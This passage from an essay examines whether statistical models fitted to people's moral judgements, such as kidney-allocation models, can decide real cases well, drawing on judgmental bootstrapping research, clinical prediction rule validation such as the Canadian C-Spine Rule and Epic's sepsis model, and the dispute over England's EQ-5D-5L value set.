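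A logistic kidney model would do very well on the tests of orderliness. It gives every patient a numerical score, so its rankings can't be circular. It receives numbers instead of sentences, so rewording a case has no effect, and it gives the same answer on any day. This consistency doesn't show that it understands fairness. Its weight on dependents reflects what participants think parents are owed only if the survey measured that. If participants only wanted to seem kind, the weight will reflect that motive instead, and the model will apply it just as consistently to every patient.

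## Can the model judge better than the people it was fitted to?

A model that only copies people's standards may still apply them better than people do, because it never gets tired or distracted. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1960s, and it provides the strongest empirical argument for using a fitted moral model to decide real cases.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges from a phone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist seldom learns what happened to the callers, so nobody can work out from past outcomes which signs matter most. Suppose the judgements correlate at 0.40 with what callers go on to do. Removing random fluctuations from the judgements should raise that figure, even without collecting outcomes. The psychologist has good days and bad days, and might not judge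 the same call the same way twice, which makes the judgements less accurate.

To remove them, a researcher fits a weighted sum to the psychologist's own judgements and then uses the sum in the psychologist's place. The researcher does not need to know which callers attempted suicide. Psychologists call this method bootstrapping, which means something else in statistics.

### Clinicians against their own models

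Goldberg tested the idea on a task with recorded outcomes. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Each patient also had a diagnosis, either psychotic or neurotic. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses and the typical model's at 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

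Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient worked better than the typical model (a correlation of 0.35). A model of that average did slightly worse than the average itself (0.33), presumably because averaging had already cancelled out most of the individual lapses. A kidney model fitted to a large population may likewise be no better than a large panel that judges every case, but no hospital can convene a panel in the middle of the night. Conitzer (2023) says in lecture slides that learning from people will at best produce human-level moral decisions, but that these might be better than any one person's because voting removes individual errors.

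### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the effect with an equation from the lens model, a framework that grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. As the Brunswik Society (2025) explains, the framework treats the environment and the judge symmetrically. Both the truth and the judge's answer depend on the same pieces of information, called cues. The equation has four terms:

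- *Predictability* is the correlation between the truth and the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts it.
- *Consistency* is the correlation between the judge's answers and the weighted sum that best predicts those answers.
- *Match* is the correlation between these two weighted sums.
- *Unmodelled knowledge* is the correlation between what the first sum misses about the truth and what the second misses about the judge's answers.

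If every quantity is on a standard scale with the same spread, the truth and the judgement each split into a weighted sum and a remainder:

truth = predictability × best sum + √(1 − predictability²) × remainder of the truth

judgement = consistency × judge's sum + √(1 − consistency²) × remainder of the judgement

The fitting method leaves both remainders uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with both sums. The truth and the judgement can then correlate only through their sums or through their remainders:

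judge's accuracy = match × predictability × consistency + unmodelled knowledge × √(1 − predictability²) × √(1 − consistency²)

The model of the judge always follows the judge's sum, so its consistency is 1 and the second part disappears:

model's accuracy = match × predictability

Suppose predictability is 0.8, consistency is 0.7, the match is 0.9, and the judge has no valid knowledge that the model leaves out. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. The model's accuracy is higher, at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, because the judge had a good policy but often departed from it.

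### How often the model wins

The model is usually more accurate than the judge, though by less than in this example. Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) combined results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. On average, the judges' accuracy was 0.55 and their models' was 0.64. The models' figure was calculated from the equation rather than tested on new cases, so it may be a little high. The models' advantage was greater when the truth was more predictable and when the judges were less consistent or less experienced.

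Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, studied 52 tasks, leaving out experiments that gave judges feedback because people seldom get it in real life. The models did better than the judges in 42 of the tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, but after a correction for measurement error, on a slightly smaller set of tasks, it was larger over experts. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that the method improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, cites three studies in which it improved companies' production decisions.

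It is less clear that the judges' own weights explain the models' success. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared models of judges with two cruder formulas. One gave each cue a random weight in the sensible direction. The other put the cues on a common scale and weighted them equally. The table shows the correlation between each method's answers and the truth.

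| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Teachers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
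| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights overall, and equal weights did better in every study. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which factors matter and whether each counts for or against, but bad at combining them.

Rough weights do little harm in forecasting, but they matter more in deciding who gets a kidney. Dawes points out that if two cues are uncorrelated, a formula that gives the first twice the weight of the second correlates at 0.80 with one that does the reverse. Suppose the cues are life-years gained and years waited, and both follow a bell curve. The two formulas then choose different patients in about one random pair in five, and many disputes about allocation concern those pairs. People also disagree about which features should count. Some would hold past crimes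 against a patient and others would ignore them, and anyone using equal weights would still have to decide whether to include them.

### Without an answer key

All these studies scored judges and models against a criterion, such as a diagnosis or a grade. Karelaia and Hogarth had to exclude studies that lacked one. Camerer nevertheless recommends using the method "blindly" where information about the criterion is missing or vague. This advice is reasonable for the suicide prevention centre, because each caller either attempts suicide or does not, even if the psychologist never finds out. Following up two kidney patients could show who lived longer, but not who should have had the kidney.

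There is no agreed theory to supply the answer either. Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, notes that logic, probability and strategic reasoning each have a well-defined mathematical framework, while comparable frameworks for morality are highly controversial.

A kidney survey can therefore estimate only one of the equation's four terms, consistency. The claim that the model judges better than the participants assumes that there is a right answer, that the participants' policy points roughly towards it, and that their departures from the policy contain little of value. The second assumption fails if people share a prejudice. With a match of −0.3 and the other figures as before, the judge's accuracy is −0.17 and the model's is −0.24. The model is less accurate because it applies the prejudice every time.

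The closest evidence comes from four of Kaufmann and Wittmann's tasks, in which the criterion was somebody's judgement, such as a single doctor's opinion. The average gain in these tasks was 0.03, compared with 0.08 in tasks with an objective criterion. With so few tasks, the true gain could easily be zero or negative.

Without a criterion, it is also hard to choose between two models of the same people. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. At first, 77% of the officers predicted better than the models fitted to them. After Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, many of which were highly skewed, 72% of the models beat their officers. Researchers could tell that the rescaled models were better because they knew which firms had gone bankrupt. Researchers who model kidney allocation also have to choose a scale, for example by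 deciding whether the tenth year of waiting should count as much as the first. They can check which scale fits people's choices better, but no later event will show which gives fairer decisions.

### Recognising some errors anyway

People can sometimes recognise a better moral decision without a theory that settles every case. Dawes describes how Denver's police wanted a new bullet in 1974 and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers asked policymakers what mattered in a bullet, and they named stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on all three. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight these factors, so the researchers proposed weighting them equally, and the city council accepted the bullet with the highest score.

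This bullet was better than the old one on all three counts, so any sensible weights would have favoured the change. But the researchers had eight bullets that no other bullet beat on both stopping power and harm. The choice among those eight depended on the weights, and the council's approval does not show that equal weights were right.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that people can also recognise errors in how a judgement was made. Most people accept that ignorance, inattention, confusion and bias distort moral judgements, and they criticise others for these faults, so calling them errors holds people to standards they already accept. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who argued that people who knew more about the death penalty would consider it unjust, and a study that supported his claim.

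A hospital could use this idea to make a partial answer key. It could fit a model to a surgeon's judgements when he is rested, record his choices at 3 a.m., and show him the 3 a.m. cases again months later, disguised and with full charts. If the model agreed with his later answers more often than his 3 a.m. choices did, it would have judged better than he did that night, by his own standards. The test would miss any prejudice that he also has when rested. Fitting a model to the public's answers would not correct ignorance. If most participants wrongly believe that older patients gain nothing from a transplant, the model's weights will reflect that belief.

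### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* began this line of research, gave an example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose an equation based on age, profession and personality gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the equation.

A hospital doctor might similarly favour the patient who has waited longest, but pass over that patient today because another can no longer have dialysis. If the hospital's data don't record access to dialysis, a model fitted to the doctor's decisions treats this exception as noise. In the lens model equation, the doctor's reason counts as unmodelled knowledge, which can outweigh the benefit of consistency. In the example above, the doctor would match the model's accuracy of 0.72 if unmodelled knowledge were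 about 0.50, and would reach 0.76 if it were 0.60.

Goldberg's psychologists had some knowledge that their models missed. According to the equation, replacing the typical psychologist with a model added about 0.07 to accuracy through perfect consistency, but took away nearly 0.05 by losing that knowledge. The psychologists saw only the 11 scores that went into the models, so their extra knowledge can only have been about combining the scores in ways that a weighted sum cannot. They had no other information that could have revealed an exception like the broken leg. Dawes states the same restriction when he reports finding no study in which clinical judgement beat a formula "based on the same codable input variables".

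Karelaia and Hogarth found that average unmodelled knowledge was 0.13 in tasks where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 where the experimenters supplied the cues. The models' advantage was also smaller in the first kind of task, though it did not disappear. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that these judges were using information that the researchers had left out.

The objection is stronger against a model that replaces a doctor than against one that replaces survey participants. Participants know nothing about the invented patients beyond the description, so their inconsistency cannot reflect a hidden fact about a patient. It may still reflect a threshold, or a reason that matters only in combination with another. A doctor may know something decisive that the survey left out. The hospital can add dialysis access to the data once someone has noticed the problem,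 but the next exception may depend on a different missing fact.

### Treating like cases alike

Consistency may also matter for its own sake. Participants in one kidney study departed from their usual answer to contested pairs about one time in seven. If a hospital relied on one of them, two patients with the same claims could be treated differently for no reason. Many people would call that unfair even if neither decision was clearly wrong. A fitted model avoids this inconsistency, and we can see that benefit without knowing which decisions are correct.

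A hospital that gave kidneys to the tallest patients would be perfectly consistent, since it would treat patients of equal height alike. The principle of treating like cases alike is useful only with an account of which similarities matter. A fitted model treats patients alike when their recorded features are the same, even if they differ in something important that the survey left out.

A consistent model can also repeat a majority's mistake in every case. Suppose seven doctors in ten wrongly rank a certain kind of patient second for a kidney. If a different doctor decides each case, these patients still get the kidney three times in ten, but a model that always makes the majority's choice would never give it to them.

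### Reasons to automate anyway

Some of Conitzer's reasons for automating moral decisions do not require the model to judge better than people. A driverless car that is about to crash has no time to hand control to a passenger who hasn't been watching the road. A company deciding which of its millions of users should see a sensitive advertisement can't have a person make every decision, though people can check a sample. A public health phone line might use AI only to save money, and the system would then have to decide which callers most need to speak to one of the few human staff.

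In a kidney exchange, a computer has to search an enormous number of possible combinations of donors and patients. A committee could make the final choice from a shortlist, but the computer would have to draw up that shortlist. It cannot guarantee that the list includes a good option without weighing the patients' claims, so the committee would not be making all the moral judgements.

Conitzer also argues that a policy set in advance can be fairer than deciding case by case. Auditors can test an AI system on many different inputs, and nobody can bribe it. It may still have learned unfair biases from the data, and Conitzer does not claim that the benefits of automation outweigh the risks in any of these examples.

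Letting people overrule a fixed policy whenever they like removes much of its benefit, but forbidding them to overrule it makes its mistakes more dangerous. Conitzer suggests allowing people to overrule the system only if a supermajority of human judges agrees. This would stop a surgeon from favouring a friend on their own authority. But a doctor who alone had noticed a decisive fact that the model didn't account for would have to convince several colleagues while the kidney was still usable.

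## What do clinical prediction rules teach about moving from a model to a decision?

A clinical prediction rule combines at least three facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and test results, to estimate the chance that the patient has a condition or will develop one. Like a fitted moral model, it begins as a set of weights that reproduce past data. Medical researchers ask for further evidence before a rule guides treatment, because a rule that predicts better than a doctor may still not help patients.

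### The ladder of evidence

Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, describe a ladder of evidence and what each rung allows doctors to do:

| Rung | What researchers have shown | What doctors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | The rule fits the patients used to build it | Not use it in patient care yet |
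| Narrow external validation | It predicts well for new patients in one setting | Use it cautiously for similar patients |
| Broad external validation | It predicts well in varied settings | Rely on its predictions |
| Narrow impact study | Using it improves decisions in one setting | Let it inform decisions in similar settings, cautiously |
| Broad impact study | Using it improves decisions in varied settings | Use it widely and expect patients to benefit |

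The first three rungs concern predictions, and the last two concern what happens when doctors act on them. Doctors may ignore an accurate rule, misread it, or respond to it with a treatment that doesn't help.

For clinical prediction rules, testing on held-out data from the same source counts as part of derivation. Most fitted moral models have had no testing beyond this, so by medicine's standard they are not ready even for cautious use with real patients.

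A badly designed validation study can also make a rule look better than it is. *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation* (Ban, Emparanza and colleagues, 2016) compared 287 validation studies. Rules scored about twice as high on a measure of how well they separate the sick from the healthy when the study was small or when researchers knew the diagnoses before applying the rule. Studies of the second kind sometimes compare obviously ill people with healthy ones. Testing a kidney model on pairs where nearly everyone agrees would inflate its performance in the same way.

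### A rule that climbed the ladder

Canadian emergency departments treat about 185,000 alert, stable patients a year who might have injured their necks, and fewer than 1% of them have a fracture. Doctors used to X-ray most of these patients, and many waited for hours on a board in a rigid collar. *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol* (Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2007) describes how researchers developed the Canadian C-Spine Rule to reduce the X-rays and the waiting. Doctors using the rule consider, for example, how the accident happened and whether the patient can move their neck.

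The researchers derived the rule from 8,924 patients. It identified all 151 who had important injuries and would have cut the share of patients needing X-rays from 76% to 58%. When 394 doctors at nine hospitals then applied it to 8,283 new patients, it identified 161 of 162 important injuries. That count excludes 845 patients, seven of them with important injuries, because doctors had not tested their neck movement as the rule requires.

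The rule was accurate, but doctors did not always follow it. They might also hesitate to rely on it, because missing a broken neck is far worse than missing a broken ankle. Stiell, Clement and colleagues therefore ran a trial at 12 hospitals, which they reported in *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (2009). Six hospitals, chosen at random, adopted the rule as policy. Doctors there who ordered a neck scan had to tick the rule's criteria or give a reason for overriding it.

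The share of patients scanned fell from 61.7% to 53.3% at the hospitals using the rule and rose from 52.8% to 58.9% at the other six. Without the comparison group, the researchers would have estimated the rule's effect as a reduction of 8.4 percentage points instead of 14.5. Doctors missed no fractures. The hospitals using the rule saw only 23 important injuries during the trial, so the evidence for its safety comes mainly from all three studies combined, in which it identified 99.7% of 380 injuries.

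Even this did not settle whether other users should apply the rule. *Pragmatic Strategy Empowering Paramedics to Assess Low-Risk Trauma Patients* (Vaillancourt, Charette and colleagues, 2020) describes plans for a new randomised trial in which paramedics would apply it before patients reached hospital. By the same reasoning, a trial in which a kidney model advised surgeons would not show that the model could safely make the decisions itself.

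### A model that hospitals adopted first

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had published tests of it.

Researchers usually evaluate such models by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis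 of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies with more than 900,000 patients or stays and got 0.65. According to MedCity News (2021), the model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of the Michigan patients but caught only 7% of the sepsis cases that clinicians had missed.

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Similarly, a developer might test a moral model for kidney decisions against quick online choices, while a hospital tests it against a panel's considered choices. They could report very different accuracy and both be correct.

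Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and it is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, after each system had tuned it to its own patients (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. But at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 in one system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get a very different result. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the old one.

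Wong and colleagues did not test whether the new version helps patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarises a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients that provides some evidence about sepsis warnings in general. A warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial tested the flag and the message together, so a hospital that installed only the flag could not count on the same benefit.

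### Ranking patients well and deciding badly

The AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients. Calibration is whether its percentages are right, so that about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have the event. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, as in this invented example:

| Group of 100 patients | Number who have a heart attack | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
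|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5 | 5% | 10% |
| Medium risk | 15 | 15% | 30% |
| High risk | 30 | 30% | 60% |

Both models rank the groups in the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.70. If doctors prescribe a drug to everyone with a risk of at least 20%, they treat 100 people using model A and 200 using model B. The extra 100 take a drug they don't need under the doctors' own policy.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of heart disease with nearly equal AUCs (0.771 and 0.776). At the 20% threshold, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The second, which overestimated risk, would select 206. Researchers can often correct such errors by rescaling the predictions, but only if they check for them. *Risk prediction for individual patients* examined 44 abstracts of studies validating two newer heart-risk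 scores and found that 96% reported the AUC but only 22% gave figures for calibration.

When a model helps a hospital decide which of two patients gets a kidney, calibration matters if the hospital uses the model's percentages as well as its ranking. For example, the hospital might send a case to a committee whenever the model predicts that fewer than 80% of people would agree on the choice. A poorly calibrated, overconfident model might predict 90% agreement for pairs that actually divide people 65 to 35, and the committee would never see those cases.

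### Why no validation is final

Both versions of the Epic model did much better in some places than in others. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that this is normal, because patients and the way clinicians measure things differ between places and change over time. A good result therefore shows how well a model performed in one place and period. They recommend testing a model locally before using it, then monitoring and updating it.

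In one example, 26% of patients with ovarian tumours at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. In another, a model that detected hip fractures from X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients matched on factors such as age, pain, the scanner used and the urgency of the order, the AUC fell to 0.52. The model had apparently learned little about fractures and a lot about who gets scanned, where and how urgently.

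A model's risk predictions can become less accurate over time even if it still ranks patients equally well. EuroSCORE predicts heart surgery patients' risk of dying in hospital. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, its average prediction was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, but the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would not have noticed the growing error.

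For a moral model, "another hospital" could mean a change in people, measurements or public opinion. The people might be kidney patients, transplant nurses or the public of another country instead of online workers. One hospital might count only children as dependents while another includes an elderly parent, so the same family would get a different score. Public opinion can shift over the years, for instance if people come to see heavy drinking as an illness. Testing the model on a new group of online workers with the same survey would be narrow validation, while broad validation would need all three kinds of variation.

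### How a harmful model can look accurate

Monitoring a model after deployment is also difficult because the model influences the outcomes that researchers use to check it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that offers radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital reserves it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

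With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 survive six months | 50 survive | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours get it | 70 survive | 30 survive | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die within six months, but the model's AUC rises. This happens because the model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse than others, and the policy based on that prediction widened the gap. A hospital that took the higher AUC as a sign of success would continue the policy.

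A beneficial model can look worse for the opposite reason. If doctors give extra treatment to patients a model rates as high-risk, and the treatment works, fewer of those patients die. The model's scores then distinguish less well between patients who die and those who survive, and its AUC falls.

Checking calibration would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that good calibration is not a sign of success either. Suppose that half of these patients survived before deployment, as predicted, and half still do afterwards. Then either doctors treat them as they did before, or the change in treatment makes no difference to survival. A model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore changed nothing about the outcome it predicts. (The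 proof covers a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated everyone alike.)

The model could still be useful in other ways. If radiotherapy did nothing for some patients, withholding it would spare them side effects without affecting their survival. The C-spine rule was similarly useful because it reduced scanning without changing patients' injuries.

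Updating the model can make a harmful policy permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies an artificial lung machine to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%. The model predicts 9% survival for one group of transplant patients, so they don't get the machine, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the prediction drops to 0%. The new prediction is accurate for patients who don't get the machine, but nobody learns how many of them the machine could have saved.

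A kidney model could do similar harm through its factual inputs. Suppose it ranks patients with diabetes low because they are expected to gain fewer life-years, so they get a kidney only after a long wait, when they are very ill. Their transplants then go badly, which lowers the next estimate of the life-years they would gain, and the model ranks them even lower. This could happen even while the model reproduced the public's weights perfectly.

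### When people adjust to the model

A deployed moral model might also change the views it was fitted to. Suppose 60% of people would give a kidney to a parent ahead of a childless patient, and a hospital adopts a model that always does so. If one in ten of the remaining dissenters comes to accept the practice each year, support will reach 76% after five years:

100% − 40% × 0.9⁵ = 76%

A new survey would seem to confirm the model, even if people had only got used to it.

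A little evidence suggests that AI can influence such choices. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Chan, Doyle and colleagues told participants that an AI had assessed what they cared about, but the assessment was random. Participants then chose between kidney patients, one with more dependents and the other with a longer life expectancy. Those told that they cared more about life expectancy chose the patient expected to live longer 56% of the time, compared with 45% for those who got no assessment. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Telling people that they cared more about dependents had no clear effect. In an earlier experiment, where participants had already made ten choices, neither message had a clear effect.

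Participants in these experiments received descriptions of their own values in a single session, which is very different from living under a policy for years. People may also react against a model. Dickerson and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may discount moral decisions they believe came from AI. Later agreement with a model could therefore be higher or lower than it would have been if nobody had known about the model.

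Hospital staff's agreement is hard to interpret too. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis alerts may prompt doctors to order antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and the study's definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders, so an alert could help create the diagnosis that seemed to confirm it. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is reassuring. A surgeon who sees the kidney model's choice before deciding could be influenced in the same way. If the model's choices were binding, the hospital's decisions would always match them, whether or not surgeons agreed.

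To learn what people think independently of the model, researchers could question people in regions that don't use it and have staff record their own choices before seeing the model's. They should also ask for reasons, because a rise in agreement doesn't show whether people have come to support a policy out of habit or because they have seen it work well.

### What can stand in for outcomes

An impact study of a kidney model cannot count correct decisions the way the C-spine trial counted missed injuries, because there is no set of known correct answers for kidney decisions.

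The best design for measuring the model's effects would compare places randomly assigned to use it with places assigned not to. Kidney allocation complicates this because a kidney given to one patient is no longer available to others on the same list. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about such spillovers and advises researchers to choose the units they randomise accordingly. For kidneys, those units would be whole regions with separate waiting lists. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and the model might be out of date before it ended.

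Some of the outcomes would be factual. For example, if the public wanted the sickest patients to come first, researchers could check whether those patients got kidneys sooner. Monitoring of the American lung score also relies on such outcomes. For the moral part of the decision, there are three imperfect substitutes for them.

Patients who are passed over could appeal, and the hospital could record how often reviewers change the decision and why. If many successful appeals concern access to dialysis, the model probably needs data on it. A small number of appeals is harder to interpret, since patients may be satisfied, too ill to complain, or unaware that a model was involved.

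A panel could review a random sample of decisions with full medical records, without knowing which involved the model. If it would overturn 8% of ordinary decisions and 5% of those made with the model, a study would need about 1,050 decisions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if decisions from the same region tend to be alike. The panel might share the public's prejudices, but it would notice facts that the model left out. It could also read doctors' reasons for overriding the model. In the C-spine trial, doctors ordered X-rays for 40 patients even though they had judged that the rule didn't call for them, and they rarely explained why. None of the 40 had a neck injury, but no such test exists for an override in a kidney case, so the hospital would have to require doctors to give a reason.

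Stiell and colleagues checked whether patients who went home without a scan came back within 30 days, because a mistake by the rule would have hurt them. A hospital could likewise follow the patients whom the kidney model ranks low, and record how many die waiting, how many become too ill for a transplant, and whether the same kinds of people repeatedly lose out. A high death rate among low-ranked patients would not prove that the weights are wrong, since any policy ranks someone last. But the researchers could show the results to the people whose choices set the weights. Someone who preferred a parent in 60 separate pairs may not have realised that childless patients would hardly ever get a kidney, and may want to answer differently.

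## What happened when models of public values were given real decisions?

Two public systems already use models of people's values to help decide who gets treatment, and both have needed correcting. England's health service uses a model of how the public rates different states of health to help decide which medicines to pay for. In the United States, a score based partly on people's comparisons ranks patients who need a lung transplant.

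### From a questionnaire to a price

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are worth their cost. To compare a migraine drug with a cancer drug, NICE needs a common scale for how bad different states of health are.

The scale is based on a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients report how much trouble they have with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version, the EQ-5D-5L, offers five answers to each question, so it can describe 3,125 states of health (5⁵). A *value set* gives every state a number. Full health is 1, a state as bad as being dead is 0, and a state worse than death is negative.

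The numbers come from the general public, not from patients. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reported the first English value set, based on face-to-face interviews with 996 randomly selected people. Each person completed ten time trade-offs. In each one, they imagined living for ten years in a certain health state and said how many years of full health would be equally good. An answer of seven years gives the state a value of 0.7.

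That doesn't work for a state worse than death, so the interviewer then puts ten years of full health in front of the ten bad years. Someone might think that this whole 20-year life is only as good as six healthy years. The value is then:

(6 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.4

Participants also chose the better of two states seven times, much as people in a kidney survey choose between two patients.

Devlin and colleagues then fitted a model with 20 main weights to all these answers. It starts at 1 and subtracts an amount for each kind of problem, subtracting more when the problem is more severe. The time trade-offs covered only 86 states, so most of the 3,125 values are predictions for states that nobody had valued directly. The model is a fitted moral model in the sense used here, although it concerns how bad it is to be ill, not who deserves help.

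NICE multiplies a health state's value by the time patients spend in it to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A drug that raises a patient's health from 0.6 to 0.7 for ten years gains one QALY, and so does a drug that adds two years of life in a state worth 0.5. If either costs £30,000 more than the existing treatment, the cost per QALY is £30,000. NICE (2026) announced in April that its usual threshold had become £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The value set's role is advisory, because a committee makes the final recommendation and can also consider other things, such as the severity of the disease. But changing the value set can still move a drug across the threshold.

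### An independent check of the 2018 model

*Health Economics*, a leading journal, had published the English value set after peer review. Because the value set could affect hundreds of decisions, the Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent check before NICE adopted it. The independent reviewers received the raw answers and read all 82 files of statistical code line by line. *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo, 2020) reported serious faults in both the data and the model.

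Many answers made little sense. About 29% of participants valued at least one state below the worst state the questionnaire can describe. Of those whose answers went into the model, 47% valued more than a fifth of the states inconsistently, for example by rating a state no higher than one that was clearly worse. The figure was 24% in the data for NICE's older value set.

More than half of the participants said they had difficulty deciding when two lives were equally good. Surprisingly, these people gave fewer suspect answers than the others. Hernandez Alava and colleagues suggest that they took the task seriously, while people who answered without much thought found it easy.

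The model assumed that the population contained three hidden groups, each of which multiplied the same basic deductions by a different amount, but it did not fix the size of the multipliers. Doubling all of them and halving every deduction would give exactly the same predictions, so the data could not determine either. The computer estimated the weights through a series of random steps that should eventually settle into a stable pattern, but they had not settled after 7,000 steps. The reviewers added the missing constraint and ran 60,000 steps, and they still did not settle.

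Hernandez Alava and colleagues also objected to how the model handled answers at the top of the scale. It treated a value of 1, which means full health, as though the person might have given a higher one if the scale had allowed it. No state can be better than full health, and they argued that this assumption made mild illnesses look less bad than people thought they were.

They concluded that the estimates "fall short of the required standards for decision making". The journal's reviewers could hardly have reached that conclusion, because reviewers usually don't see the raw data or code and lack the resources for a full check.

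### The defence

In *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England*, van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues (2020) replied point by point to the criticisms of their value set, calling many of them misleading or irrelevant. They said some supposedly bad answers could be real preferences. Someone who would not give up any of their life to avoid slight trouble walking will rate that state the same as full health, and the reviewers counted such ties as inconsistencies. With a stricter definition of inconsistency and everyone's answers included, 57% of participants in the English study had at least one inconsistency, compared with 75% in the study behind the older value set.

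They also argued that the errors cancelled out, because the gaps between people's answers and the model's predictions were spread almost evenly around zero, even for the inconsistent answers. The model had been fitted to those answers too, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

Their reply about mild illness is harder to accept. They compared the model's values with people's answers for the five mildest states and found no support for the charge of bias. But in all five, the model's value was 0.05 to 0.08 higher than the average answer, though much closer to the median. Van Hout and colleagues would say that the average is too low because errors near the top of the scale can only go downwards. That may be right, but then the comparison can't show who is correct.

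Their best argument was that the faults made little difference to the values. They had tried many other models, including some without the three hidden groups, and the results were similar. The time trade-offs and the simple choices also implied similar weights. If different settings of a model produce the same values for every state, NICE can use those values without knowing which setting is right. This would answer the complaint about the multipliers but not the one about the data, since every model used the same interviews.

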